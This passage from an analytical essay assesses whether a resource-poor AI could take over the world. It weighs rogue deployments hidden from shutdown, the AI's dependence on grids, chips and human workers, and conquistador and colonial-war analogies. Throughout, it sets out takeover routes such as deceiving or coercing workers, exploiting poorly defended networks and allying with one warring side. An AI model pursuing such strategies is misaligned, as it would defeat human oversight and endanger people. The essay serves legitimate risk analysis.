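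Discovery would probably slow the growth as well, by cutting the AI off from its money and suppliers. The calculation also assumes people can tell which computers to switch off. If they can't, they may have to shut down machines they need, which would do the most harm in an economy that AI already runs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026 so it could study this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

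## What thinking alone cannot supply

AI copies that people could not find or switch off would still need electricity and working chips, which people supply. An AI that started from few resources, as premise (3) supposes, would therefore have to overcome the people who run the power stations and factories, and also take over their work or keep them doing it.

### Killing the people who run the grid

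In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that losing to a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". An essay from AI Impacts replies that this would be suicide for the AI. Both sides can lose a conflict, so making the other side lose is not enough to win.

AI runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few companies at each stage. Much of the knowledge needed is known only to engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

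A machine economy that could sustain itself would need at least:

- power stations or solar panels, with the means to repair them
- mines, refineries and chemical plants
- factories that make chips, and the factories that make their equipment
- transport between all of these
- robots that can build and repair everything on the list, including one another
- the practical skills that workers now learn on the job.

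If any of these were missing, the economy would eventually stop, though it might take a very long time. The hidden group of 20,000 AI workers described earlier runs on 10,000 chips. If a chip lasts six years on average, the group would need about 1,700 replacements a year. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025. If chips in storage did not deteriorate, that stock would last the group a thousand years. Solar panels last for decades, so the group might also manage without the grid.

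A small group of machines could keep running on equipment people left behind while it learned to make new chips, provided it had robots good enough to do the work. An AI running millions of copies of itself would use up its spare parts far sooner.

The AI Impacts essay considers whether an AI could work out how to do everything itself. The AI might manage this, but unless it tested its skills first, it would be risking its future on things it had never done. Capable robot hands would not remove the risk, since most people have capable hands and still take a long time to learn a trade. Testing would also expose the AI, because people would notice a program making semiconductors far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

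This argument is about what a careful AI would choose to do. It assumes the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive, though the essay acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans. An AI that killed everyone and then stopped when the power failed would still have defeated humanity. A commenter under the essay accepts that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thinks the interesting question is how many. The commenter complains that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways of making it easier.

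### What a falling apple reveals

An AI would need people for less time if it could replace experiments with thought. Yudkowsky makes an extreme claim about this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, sending Earth one bit per second for about a month and a half. More messages follow at ten-year intervals. People study the messages for decades and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

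Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The AI would be seriously considering the theory, he writes, though it might favor another.

Yudkowsky bases this on how much information data can hold. On average, one bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. At best, n bits can single out one theory from 2^n equally likely ones, so 20 bits could pick one from a million. One webcam image contains millions of bits, which leaves enormous room for a mind better than Einstein's. He would bet that no mind will ever come close to this limit, though not at extreme odds.

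titotal, who is a computational physicist, replies that most of those bits are repetitive or irrelevant. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains a lot of data and tells the viewer almost nothing. titotal accepts that an AI might learn from three frames that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But further frames would add less and less, and none of them would reveal why the apple falls. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture, so an AI that preferred simple theories would have reason to choose another one.

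Watching two apples fall would even seem to count against Newton, because they do not visibly move towards each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a meter apart, Newton's law gives:

force = (6.7 × 10^-11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^-11 meters per second squared. In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a meter. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it leaves out the division by mass. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure gravity between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out drafts.

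titotal also played a trick on readers, who were invited to work out relativity from a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Both pictures were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky could be right that the AI would think of relativity, but titotal gives good reasons why it could not tell that relativity was true, which an engineer needs to know. Yudkowsky has rejected one piece of apparent support for his view. In the discussion of *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong post about a program that found physical laws in measurements, he called the program's achievement "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

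A real AI would start with far more than three frames of video, because it would have read physics textbooks. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans eventually read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, and get the aliens' laboratories to make the humans' first machines. They still depend on the aliens' measurements and labor. In practice, the dispute is about how much existing measurements would help an AI design something nobody has ever built.

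### Molecular machines

The best-known example is molecular nanotechnology. In a 1991 thesis, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecule-scale factories with belts, gears and arms that would assemble products piece by piece. A factory that could copy itself would multiply as bacteria do. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group, later planned a version that might fit on a desktop. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it would turn simple materials such as natural gas into diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place.

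Yudkowsky uses this example in *AGI Ruin* because machines that copied themselves using sunlight and air would end an AI's dependence on people. They would need no grid, mines or chip factories. He calls the example a "lower bound", meaning that physics seems to allow at least this much and a superintelligence might find something better. He and Soares say something similar about the technologies in their book. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that the particular machines are speculative, and that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics. This is their Stockfish argument applied to engineering, and it has the same gap, because knowing that a limit exists is not enough to work out how quickly an AI could approach it, or with what equipment.

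titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what had become of the research. The collaboration had expected to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications it listed were theoretical or computational. One simulated a very basic step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool cannot grip an atom, so it has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then ripping your hand away.

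In the simulation, withdrawing the tool usually tore the atoms back off the surface. The better of the two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, reported that the same design worked every time. An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but nobody managed to run one.

Only one experimental team joined the project, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface, then switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that 33 years after researchers first wrote the IBM logo in single atoms, nobody had used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular factories by 2010. titotal guesses that they are at least 60 years away at the current rate of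 research, if they are possible at all.

### Simulation and the laboratory

An AI could speed up this research by simulating molecules instead of handling them. But nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly except for very small systems, so chemists use approximations. With one common method, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and with a more accurate one, it grows with the seventh power. Simulating a system ten times larger therefore takes about 1,000 times as long with the first method and 10 million times as long with the second.

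A superintelligence might well invent better methods. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this doubt less often after Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did it. The program solved a problem that many people had thought far too hard, but it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Researchers working on molecular factories have no comparable collection, so an AI would need new experiments to find out which of its approximations to trust.

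Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but it is less clear how much better an artificial one could be. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a LessWrong post, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made of rare materials would have the same problem. A microscopic machine also could not melt its materials as many 3D printers do, because large temperature differences do not last at that scale.

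Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, told titotal that the important question is what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He put the chance that they would build some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and that it would be made of diamond-like material at about 5%. titotal thought the need for experiments would hold the AIs back, because they would work at a human pace in human laboratories, and people would have to spend years building automated ones.

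Kokotajlo replied that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants". But titotal doubted that such a nation would keep the secret. Both admit that they are guessing. Kokotajlo's estimate also applies only to AIs that already command a country. An AI with a few rented servers would have to build the technology in secret, which he agrees would probably be much harder.

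titotal's criticism is also limited. In a comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong version of the post, titotal says it examined one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

### Designing proteins in 2026

Protein design shows how far AI can already replace experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that appeared to bind to five chosen targets. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. It reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, or about 11%, bound to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, had achieved 19% in its original paper.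 When the GPT-6 models did the easier job of rewriting parts of existing small antibodies, 70% of the new versions bound.

Needing only about nine attempts for each success is impressive, but someone had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked. Suppose an AI needs ten molecular parts, and each design has the same independent chance of working:

| Chance that a design works | Chance that ten untested designs all work | Tests needed, on average, to find ten working parts |
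|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 in 4 billion | about 90 |
| 70% | 1 in 35 | about 14 |
| 99% | 9 in 10 | about 10 |

At the 11% rate, an AI that needed ten working parts would almost certainly fail without testing, but with a laboratory it would need only about 90 tests. A superintelligence that was right 99% of the time could probably get ten parts right without testing, but its chance of getting 500 right would be below 1%. A real machine part also has to do much more than bind to something. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that an AI could need much less laboratory work than human designers do, but it would still have to find someone to do that work.

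### Robots in 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

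The trial shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job in a real factory. At its 96% success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would get 40 wrong, and in today's factories a person would have to correct them. The model was less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model it was compared with never managed to close the toolbox or sweep up the rubbish.

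General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The test measures how well a model can learn to use an unfamiliar body with little practice, which an AI taking over human jobs would have to do many times. But a simulated robot does not wear out, and the simulation includes only the physics its programmers put in.

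Tests with real robots avoid these problems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot and completed 41.2% of its attempts at 16 tasks, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, and no AI had done either in that test before.

Robots are improving so fast that their clumsiness may not protect people for long. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-testing company Playground, reports on five sets of tasks that the company has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system gets right at least four times in five rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three more months. Two general-purpose language models now top the company's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground also says that robots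 are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

None of these tests involved running a power station, making chips or repairing other robots. An AI would also need enough robots to replace the people who do those jobs, and for now people run the factories that would make the robots.

### Ways around the dependence

The AI could wait until companies had built robots that could maintain themselves. Progress in 2026 makes this more believable. But by then the AI would be running the factories, so it would no longer be acting from limited resources. Waiting would also give people years to discover its intentions or build other AIs that might oppose it.

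The AI could instead keep people working through pay, deceit or threats. The AI Impacts essay objects that it would need the cooperation of everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a small group of its choice. This probably overstates the difficulty. Most people at a power station work for wages and rarely deal with the company's ultimate owners, so an AI that controlled their employers would not have to persuade them one by one. If the workers found out, some might strike or sabotage the equipment, and the AI would then have to rely on force.

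This second route requires living workers for years, perhaps decades, so the AI would at first have to conquer humanity instead of killing everyone. It would also have to gain control of companies or governments before it could give orders through them. An AI with money and internet access might manage that, but it would need time and have to avoid being caught.

The remaining reply is that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do. It could learn more from each one and run many at once. This would make a takeover faster, but some tests take time regardless of the experimenter's intelligence. An afternoon of testing can't establish that a machine part will last five years, for example. How much these delays matter depends on how fast the takeover is predicted to be. An AI that had to succeed within days would need almost every design to work the first time, while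 one with ten years could still succeed after thousands of failures, provided nobody discovered what the experiments were for.

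## Small forces that conquered empires

An AI that needed people to run its power stations and laboratories would have to gain control of a society far larger than itself. Small groups of humans have done this before. In the early 16th century, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas with the help of local allies, and a Portuguese force of about a thousand seized ports around the Indian Ocean. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from these conquests that an AI with limited resources might take over the world.

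Kokotajlo was answering people who held that, to win, an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. They reasoned that an AI would first appear in some laboratory with very little money, so it could win only with godlike intelligence or technology. He says he had heard versions of this view from Christiano and from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who commented on his draft. He offers the conquests as counterexamples because the invaders were all far weaker than the societies they attacked.

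### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, later called Aztecs, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés fought and then allied with the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, and entered the capital that November.

Cortés had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission, and in 1520 a larger Spanish force landed to arrest him. He defeated it and took over its men. The Mexica then drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, American Historical Review, 2003) puts the losses at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala, came back in May 1521 with a far bigger army and captured the city.

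Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother and agreed to meet because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for some months and then killed him. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. They did not gain complete control until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

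In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan a campaign to capture key ports around the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his progress, since his attack on Aden failed that year and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

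### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world in a short time, despite four handicaps:

1. It has a tiny fraction of the world's resources.
2. Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the place it is invading.
4. Its members quarrel among themselves.

He infers that an AI might need no new physical technology, because better software for drones, military intelligence and propaganda could be enough. The AI also wouldn't need unlimited powers of persuasion if it were as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was to his. He concludes only that a takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think.

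Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. They would have known the country much better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had acquired from earlier conquests.

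A few months later, in a short talk titled *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described how such a force grows. He said that a military takeover is largely a matter of convincing people to obey. The invader can fight its rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. If every new alliance had doubled Cortés's army, eight alliances would have increased it from 500 to 128,000.

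A commenter on the transcript of Kokotajlo's talk adds that once an invader's advantage is large enough for each conquest to help with the next, the size of the final empire depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter compares this to the richest people in the world, whose wealth comes from owning businesses that can grow as large as the world economy allows, rather than from being a million times cleverer or harder-working than everyone else.

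Another commenter points out that growth by conquest has usually stopped well short of the whole world. Large premodern empires tended to reach about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million but split within a generation. Kokotajlo replies that distance and language make a large empire harder to hold together. An AI would have less trouble with either, though copies of it could still come into conflict.

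### Weapons and horses

Townsend thinks the technological gap was much wider than Kokotajlo does. On open ground, she writes, the Spaniards were nearly invincible. Their crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armor, while their steel armor stopped most arrows, so it hardly mattered that the Mexica could shoot six times as fast. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. After the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought for several weeks before he lost a man.

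The advantage was smaller in confined places. Most of the Spaniards who died in the expulsion were fleeing along narrow causeways, and on at least two other occasions the Mexica or their allies killed more than 40 Spaniards in a gorge. Kokotajlo adds that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for the local cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Historians also disagree about which weapons mattered. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* attacks the heroic version of these events, gives most credit to the long steel sword, according to Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*. The reviewer thinks he underrates horses. Restall also warns that using weapons to explain everything is a new version of "the old superiority myth", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

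Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, explain why the same weapons achieved much more in some places than in others. Even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies that had been cut off from the technology of Europe and Asia. The Incas had never faced guns, steel or cavalry. Subrahmanyam and Parker say that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal empire in India, which had all three.

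Albuquerque was the only one of the three whose enemies had guns and steel. His main advantage was at sea. The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) attributes Portuguese success to gunnery, ships, seamanship and the deliberate use of terror. But Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook account, says the Portuguese took most of their bases from small, weak states. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Albuquerque wanted ports and never tried to conquer whole empires.

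The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the innovations usually credited with Europe's conquests were absent from its expeditions overseas. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans ruled the sea by default, because the large land powers nearby cared little about fighting or trading there. On land, Europeans often had to defer to local rulers. A StrategyPage reviewer of the book notes that before 1800 Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, and held mostly small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia.

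Albuquerque's career therefore shows that a small force could take a profitable network of ports from opponents with similar weapons. An AI would probably start in a similar position, because its opponents would own all the technology it could use. To gain an advantage like Cortés's, it would have to invent something new, which would require laboratory work. But it might not need to if people had neglected some area as the Asian empires neglected the sea. Poorly defended computer networks are the obvious candidate. Control of the sea did not give Portugal control of India, but modern governments and armies depend far more on computer networks than Indian states depended on the sea, so an AI that dominated those networks would have more power over its opponents.

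### Disease and civil war

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had left out the main cause, disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that smallpox and other European diseases had wrecked American societies before the invaders fought them. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir around 1526, and their deaths set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

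Kokotajlo replied that if an epidemic kills 90% of a society 10,000 times the size of an invading force, the survivors outnumber the invaders by 1,000 to one, so the conquest still needs explaining. Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command has gone and too few people are left to bring in the harvest. Kokotajlo later said that the losses at the time were closer to half.

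The objections led him to add "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. After reading what he calls "three giant history books", he withdrew the qualification and said his original claims were correct.

He has a fair case for Mexico, where smallpox struck after Cortés had already entered Tenochtitlan and allied with the Tlaxcalans. It killed people on both sides, so Townsend accepts that it may not have decided the war. But everything Cortés had gained before smallpox struck ended in the disaster of 1520, and he took the city only after the epidemic.

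The qualification seems worth keeping for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war both came before the invasion. Historians also still treat disease as an explanation. Restall puts it first among his five causes of the Spanish victory, and Sharman relies on it to explain why Europeans did better in the Americas than in Asia.

Kokotajlo's other reply was that disorder is common. Civil wars break out often enough without epidemics that an invader can wait for one. Albuquerque succeeded without a plague or civil war, although he exploited local conflicts. An AI could also wait for a crisis or try to start one, though waiting would give people more time to find the AI.

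### One soldier in a hundred

By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the invading army was overwhelmingly local. Kokotajlo puts it at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Cortés's own count of the Spaniards, which Townsend quotes, is slightly lower, at about 904 men on April 28, 1521 (86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers).

| Local allies | Share of the army with 1,000 Spaniards | Share with 904 Spaniards |
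|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 89 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 222 |

Both sides in Cortés's war with the Mexica had large armies. Kokotajlo estimates that the Mexica had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Depending on which figures are right, Cortés's side had between about a quarter and two and a half times as many men.

Historians have increasingly described the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a war among native peoples. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) complains that scholars have asked for centuries how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. He calls this question, which Kokotajlo also asks, misleading. The historian Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck recommends, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Publishers Weekly's review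 of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* similarly sums up his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

The local allies may also have made many of the decisions. *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Cañizares-Esguerra's review of a later book by Restall, reports that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to the city of Cholula, where the invaders massacred the local lords. Cortés told his king that he was preventing a betrayal, but in Restall's account the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre because Cholula had recently left their alliance for the Mexica. Leading families from Texcoco, a city near the capital, later joined the Tlaxcalans for the siege.

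Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or died without their allies, but argues that technology kept those allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans made peace after Cortés burned more than ten of their villages. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many allies left. According to Cortés, they returned just after another ship brought powder and crossbows.

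Much of this evidence comes from Cortés's letters, which Townsend herself distrusts on other matters, and Cortés had good reason to present his allies as dependent on him. But anyone who accepts Restall's version has to explain why the Tlaxcalans, who supplied so many of the soldiers, did not end up ruling Mexico. Part of the answer is that Spanish rule came slowly. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the conquerors at first left most local rulers in place and gave the Tlaxcalans a favored status. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and established their authority over the whole region.

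### Experience

Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' skill to practice. Spain had conquered the Canary Islands before it reached Mexico, and Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's. The Portuguese had spent more than a century building forts and capturing ports along the African coast. The peoples they attacked had no comparable experience of strangers from across an ocean.

Townsend describes a similar imbalance in information. Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, had the coast watched, sent painters to record the Spaniards' numbers and received constant reports as they approached. But when his priests searched their libraries to learn who the strangers were, they found nothing. Europeans, by contrast, circulated printed accounts of their discoveries. The artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica treasures at an exhibition in Brussels in July 1520, over a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

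Experience did not guarantee success. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, who had served with Cortés and fought a long war in Guatemala, set out in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes, then found that another Spaniard had got there first. Kokotajlo himself mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas until they starved, so his three cases are a selection.

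The most famous example of the invaders' cunning may also be partly invented. Kokotajlo repeats the story that Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. Townsend finds good evidence for an arrest only in April 1520, when the rival Spanish force had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. Until then Cortés was probably Moctezuma's guest. He had a legal motive to claim otherwise, since his king could annex only territory that submitted freely or that Spain won in a just war, and if Moctezuma had already submitted, the Mexica who fought back were rebels.

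Restall is even harsher. He thinks Moctezuma kept the Spaniards near his zoo as additions to his collection, and HistoryNet quotes him calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky.

Kokotajlo anticipated this kind of objection. He writes that if the invaders were no more cunning than their victims, his conclusion is even stronger, because a small force can win without being cleverer. That is true only if an AI would also have whatever gave the Spaniards victory. If a mediocre captain won because of steel, smallpox and alliances with the empire's local enemies, his victory is poor evidence for what intelligence can achieve.

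No AI has any experience of taking over the world, though Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The handicap chess results give some reason to doubt him, since engines became much better at playing with missing pieces after training for it. But Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, while an AI that had learned from human writing would know a great deal about its opponents, including how earlier conquerors had won.

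### Ships from home

According to Kokotajlo, the invaders more or less completed all three conquests without support from home, though he notes that Albuquerque had more support than the others. He means, correctly, that Spain and Portugal never committed anything close to their full strength, but the reinforcements may still have been important.

Cortés landed with about 500 men, and the Mexica killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards in 1520. The following April he had 904 men. More than 400 of them must have been newcomers, and probably far more, since many of the original 500 had died. Some of the newcomers came from the force sent to arrest him. Townsend counts seven more ships with men and supplies in mid-1520 and another three in early 1521. She considers the ships more important than any weapon or horse, because they could keep bringing men and supplies indefinitely. Before he attacked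 the capital, Cortés built forts to protect the road to the coast.

Because of the ships, towns that might have helped kill a few hundred stranded Spaniards also had to consider who would come next. Kokotajlo grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to claim they represented a powerful king even to gain an audience.

An AI that could keep adding copies of itself would have something like this supply of reinforcements. But its opponents own most of the computers those copies would need, whereas Cortés did not depend on the Mexica for new soldiers. A hidden AI also could not threaten anyone with the power behind it without revealing that it existed.

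The quarrels among the Spaniards hurt Cortés more than Kokotajlo's fourth point suggests. When the rival force arrived, he had to leave Tenochtitlan with most of his men to fight it, and Townsend thinks the visible split encouraged the Mexica to rebel. He recovered because the defeated Spaniards joined him. Rival AIs might also join the winner, but if their goals differed from its own, they might instead help people defeat it.

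### What allies would mean for an AI

If the historians are right that local people did most of the fighting, this supports Kokotajlo's argument in one way, because an AI would not need its own army if it could find people who wanted to win a war they were already fighting. He suggests imagining a conflict between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, with obedient humans suppressing the rest.

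The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join the Spaniards. They hated the Mexica and could not safely take on a second powerful enemy. A government that was losing a war, or feared it soon would, might accept help from an AI for similar reasons, even if it knew the risks. After their defeat in 1520, the surviving Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed them but renewed the alliance instead. The owners of the computers an AI ran on might likewise decide to leave them switched on.

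But the same facts weaken the claim that intelligence can replace resources. The army that took Tenochtitlan had enormous resources, nearly all of them local. Cortés's success shows that a small group can join a powerful coalition and end up in control, which is much easier than defeating everyone. To defeat humanity, an AI would eventually have to overpower its human allies as well. The Spaniards could overpower their allies partly because more ships kept arriving, and an AI would have to gain strength in some similar way while its allies watched.

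A superintelligence's human allies would also know more than the Tlaxcalans, who had never seen what became of people who helped Europeans. Modern governments can read about what happened to the Tlaxcalans, and they would probably have their own AI advisers, some of which might warn them.

The part of Kokotajlo's argument that still stands is his reply to the people he was addressing, that a newcomer does not need more power than everyone else combined at the start if its opponents are divided and it can grow as it wins. This applies best to an AI that has money and internet access and can offer its services to one side of an existing conflict. It gives little support to the claim about a confined AI, since even Pizarro arrived with 168 armed men who could move freely.

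The argument would fail if governments recognized the AI as a common enemy and acted together. The Mexica tried to organize that kind of resistance by offering a year's relief from tribute to towns that refused to join the Spaniards. Townsend thinks the offer had little chance against the immediate threat of horsemen with lances. The Spaniards burned several towns that had received messengers from Tenochtitlan, and the next day three chiefs from those towns came to ask Cortés for forgiveness.

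## Later wars between unequal powers

Steel and horses gave the Spaniards an advantage over the Mexica, but a thousand Spaniards still needed tens of thousands of allies. By the late 19th century, industrial armies had machine guns, rapid-firing rifles and steam gunboats, while some of their opponents still relied largely on spears. If better weapons could ever make up for small numbers, they should have done so in these wars.

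### Omdurman

On September 2, 1898, General Herbert Kitchener's army of 25,800 men fought between 35,000 and 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state in Sudan, outside Omdurman. About 8,200 of Kitchener's men were British and the rest were Egyptian and Sudanese. His artillery opened fire at about 2,750 meters, and machine guns and rifles joined in as the Mahdists came closer. Nobody in the first large charge got within 50 meters of his trenches. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, even Egyptian soldiers with obsolete rifles stopped attacks at 500 yards, far beyond the range of the best-armed Mahdists.

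Kitchener lost 48 dead and about 400 wounded. His army killed between 10,000 and 12,000 of the enemy and wounded some 13,000 more.

Better weapons decided the battle of Omdurman in 1898, but Kitchener needed more than two years to bring them up the Nile. The Mahdists had already beaten better-armed enemies, destroying an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and capturing Khartoum in 1885. Kitchener was also supplied by governments in London and Cairo, which the Mahdists could not reach. An AI on a few rented servers would have no such source of supplies beyond its enemies' reach.

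### Isandlwana and Adwa

On January 22, 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, mostly armed with spears, attacked a British camp at Isandlwana in southern Africa. The British commander had led much of his force away that morning to look for them. Roughly 1,800 soldiers defended the camp with modern rifles and two field guns, and more than 1,300 of them died.

The Heritage Portal's *British Ammunition Expenditure / Kill Ratio at the Battles of Isandlwana and Rorke's Drift* explains that an army with superior firepower must shoot its enemies before they get close and not run short of ammunition. It is hard to say exactly what went wrong at Isandlwana. The historian Ian Knight, whom Thompson quotes, says that all the most valuable evidence is missing.

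A few hours later, at the nearby mission station of Rorke's Drift, about 150 men behind a barricade held off between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulus, and only 17 of the defenders died. They were even more heavily outnumbered than the men at Isandlwana, but the barricade kept most of the Zulus from reaching them. Britain then sent reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

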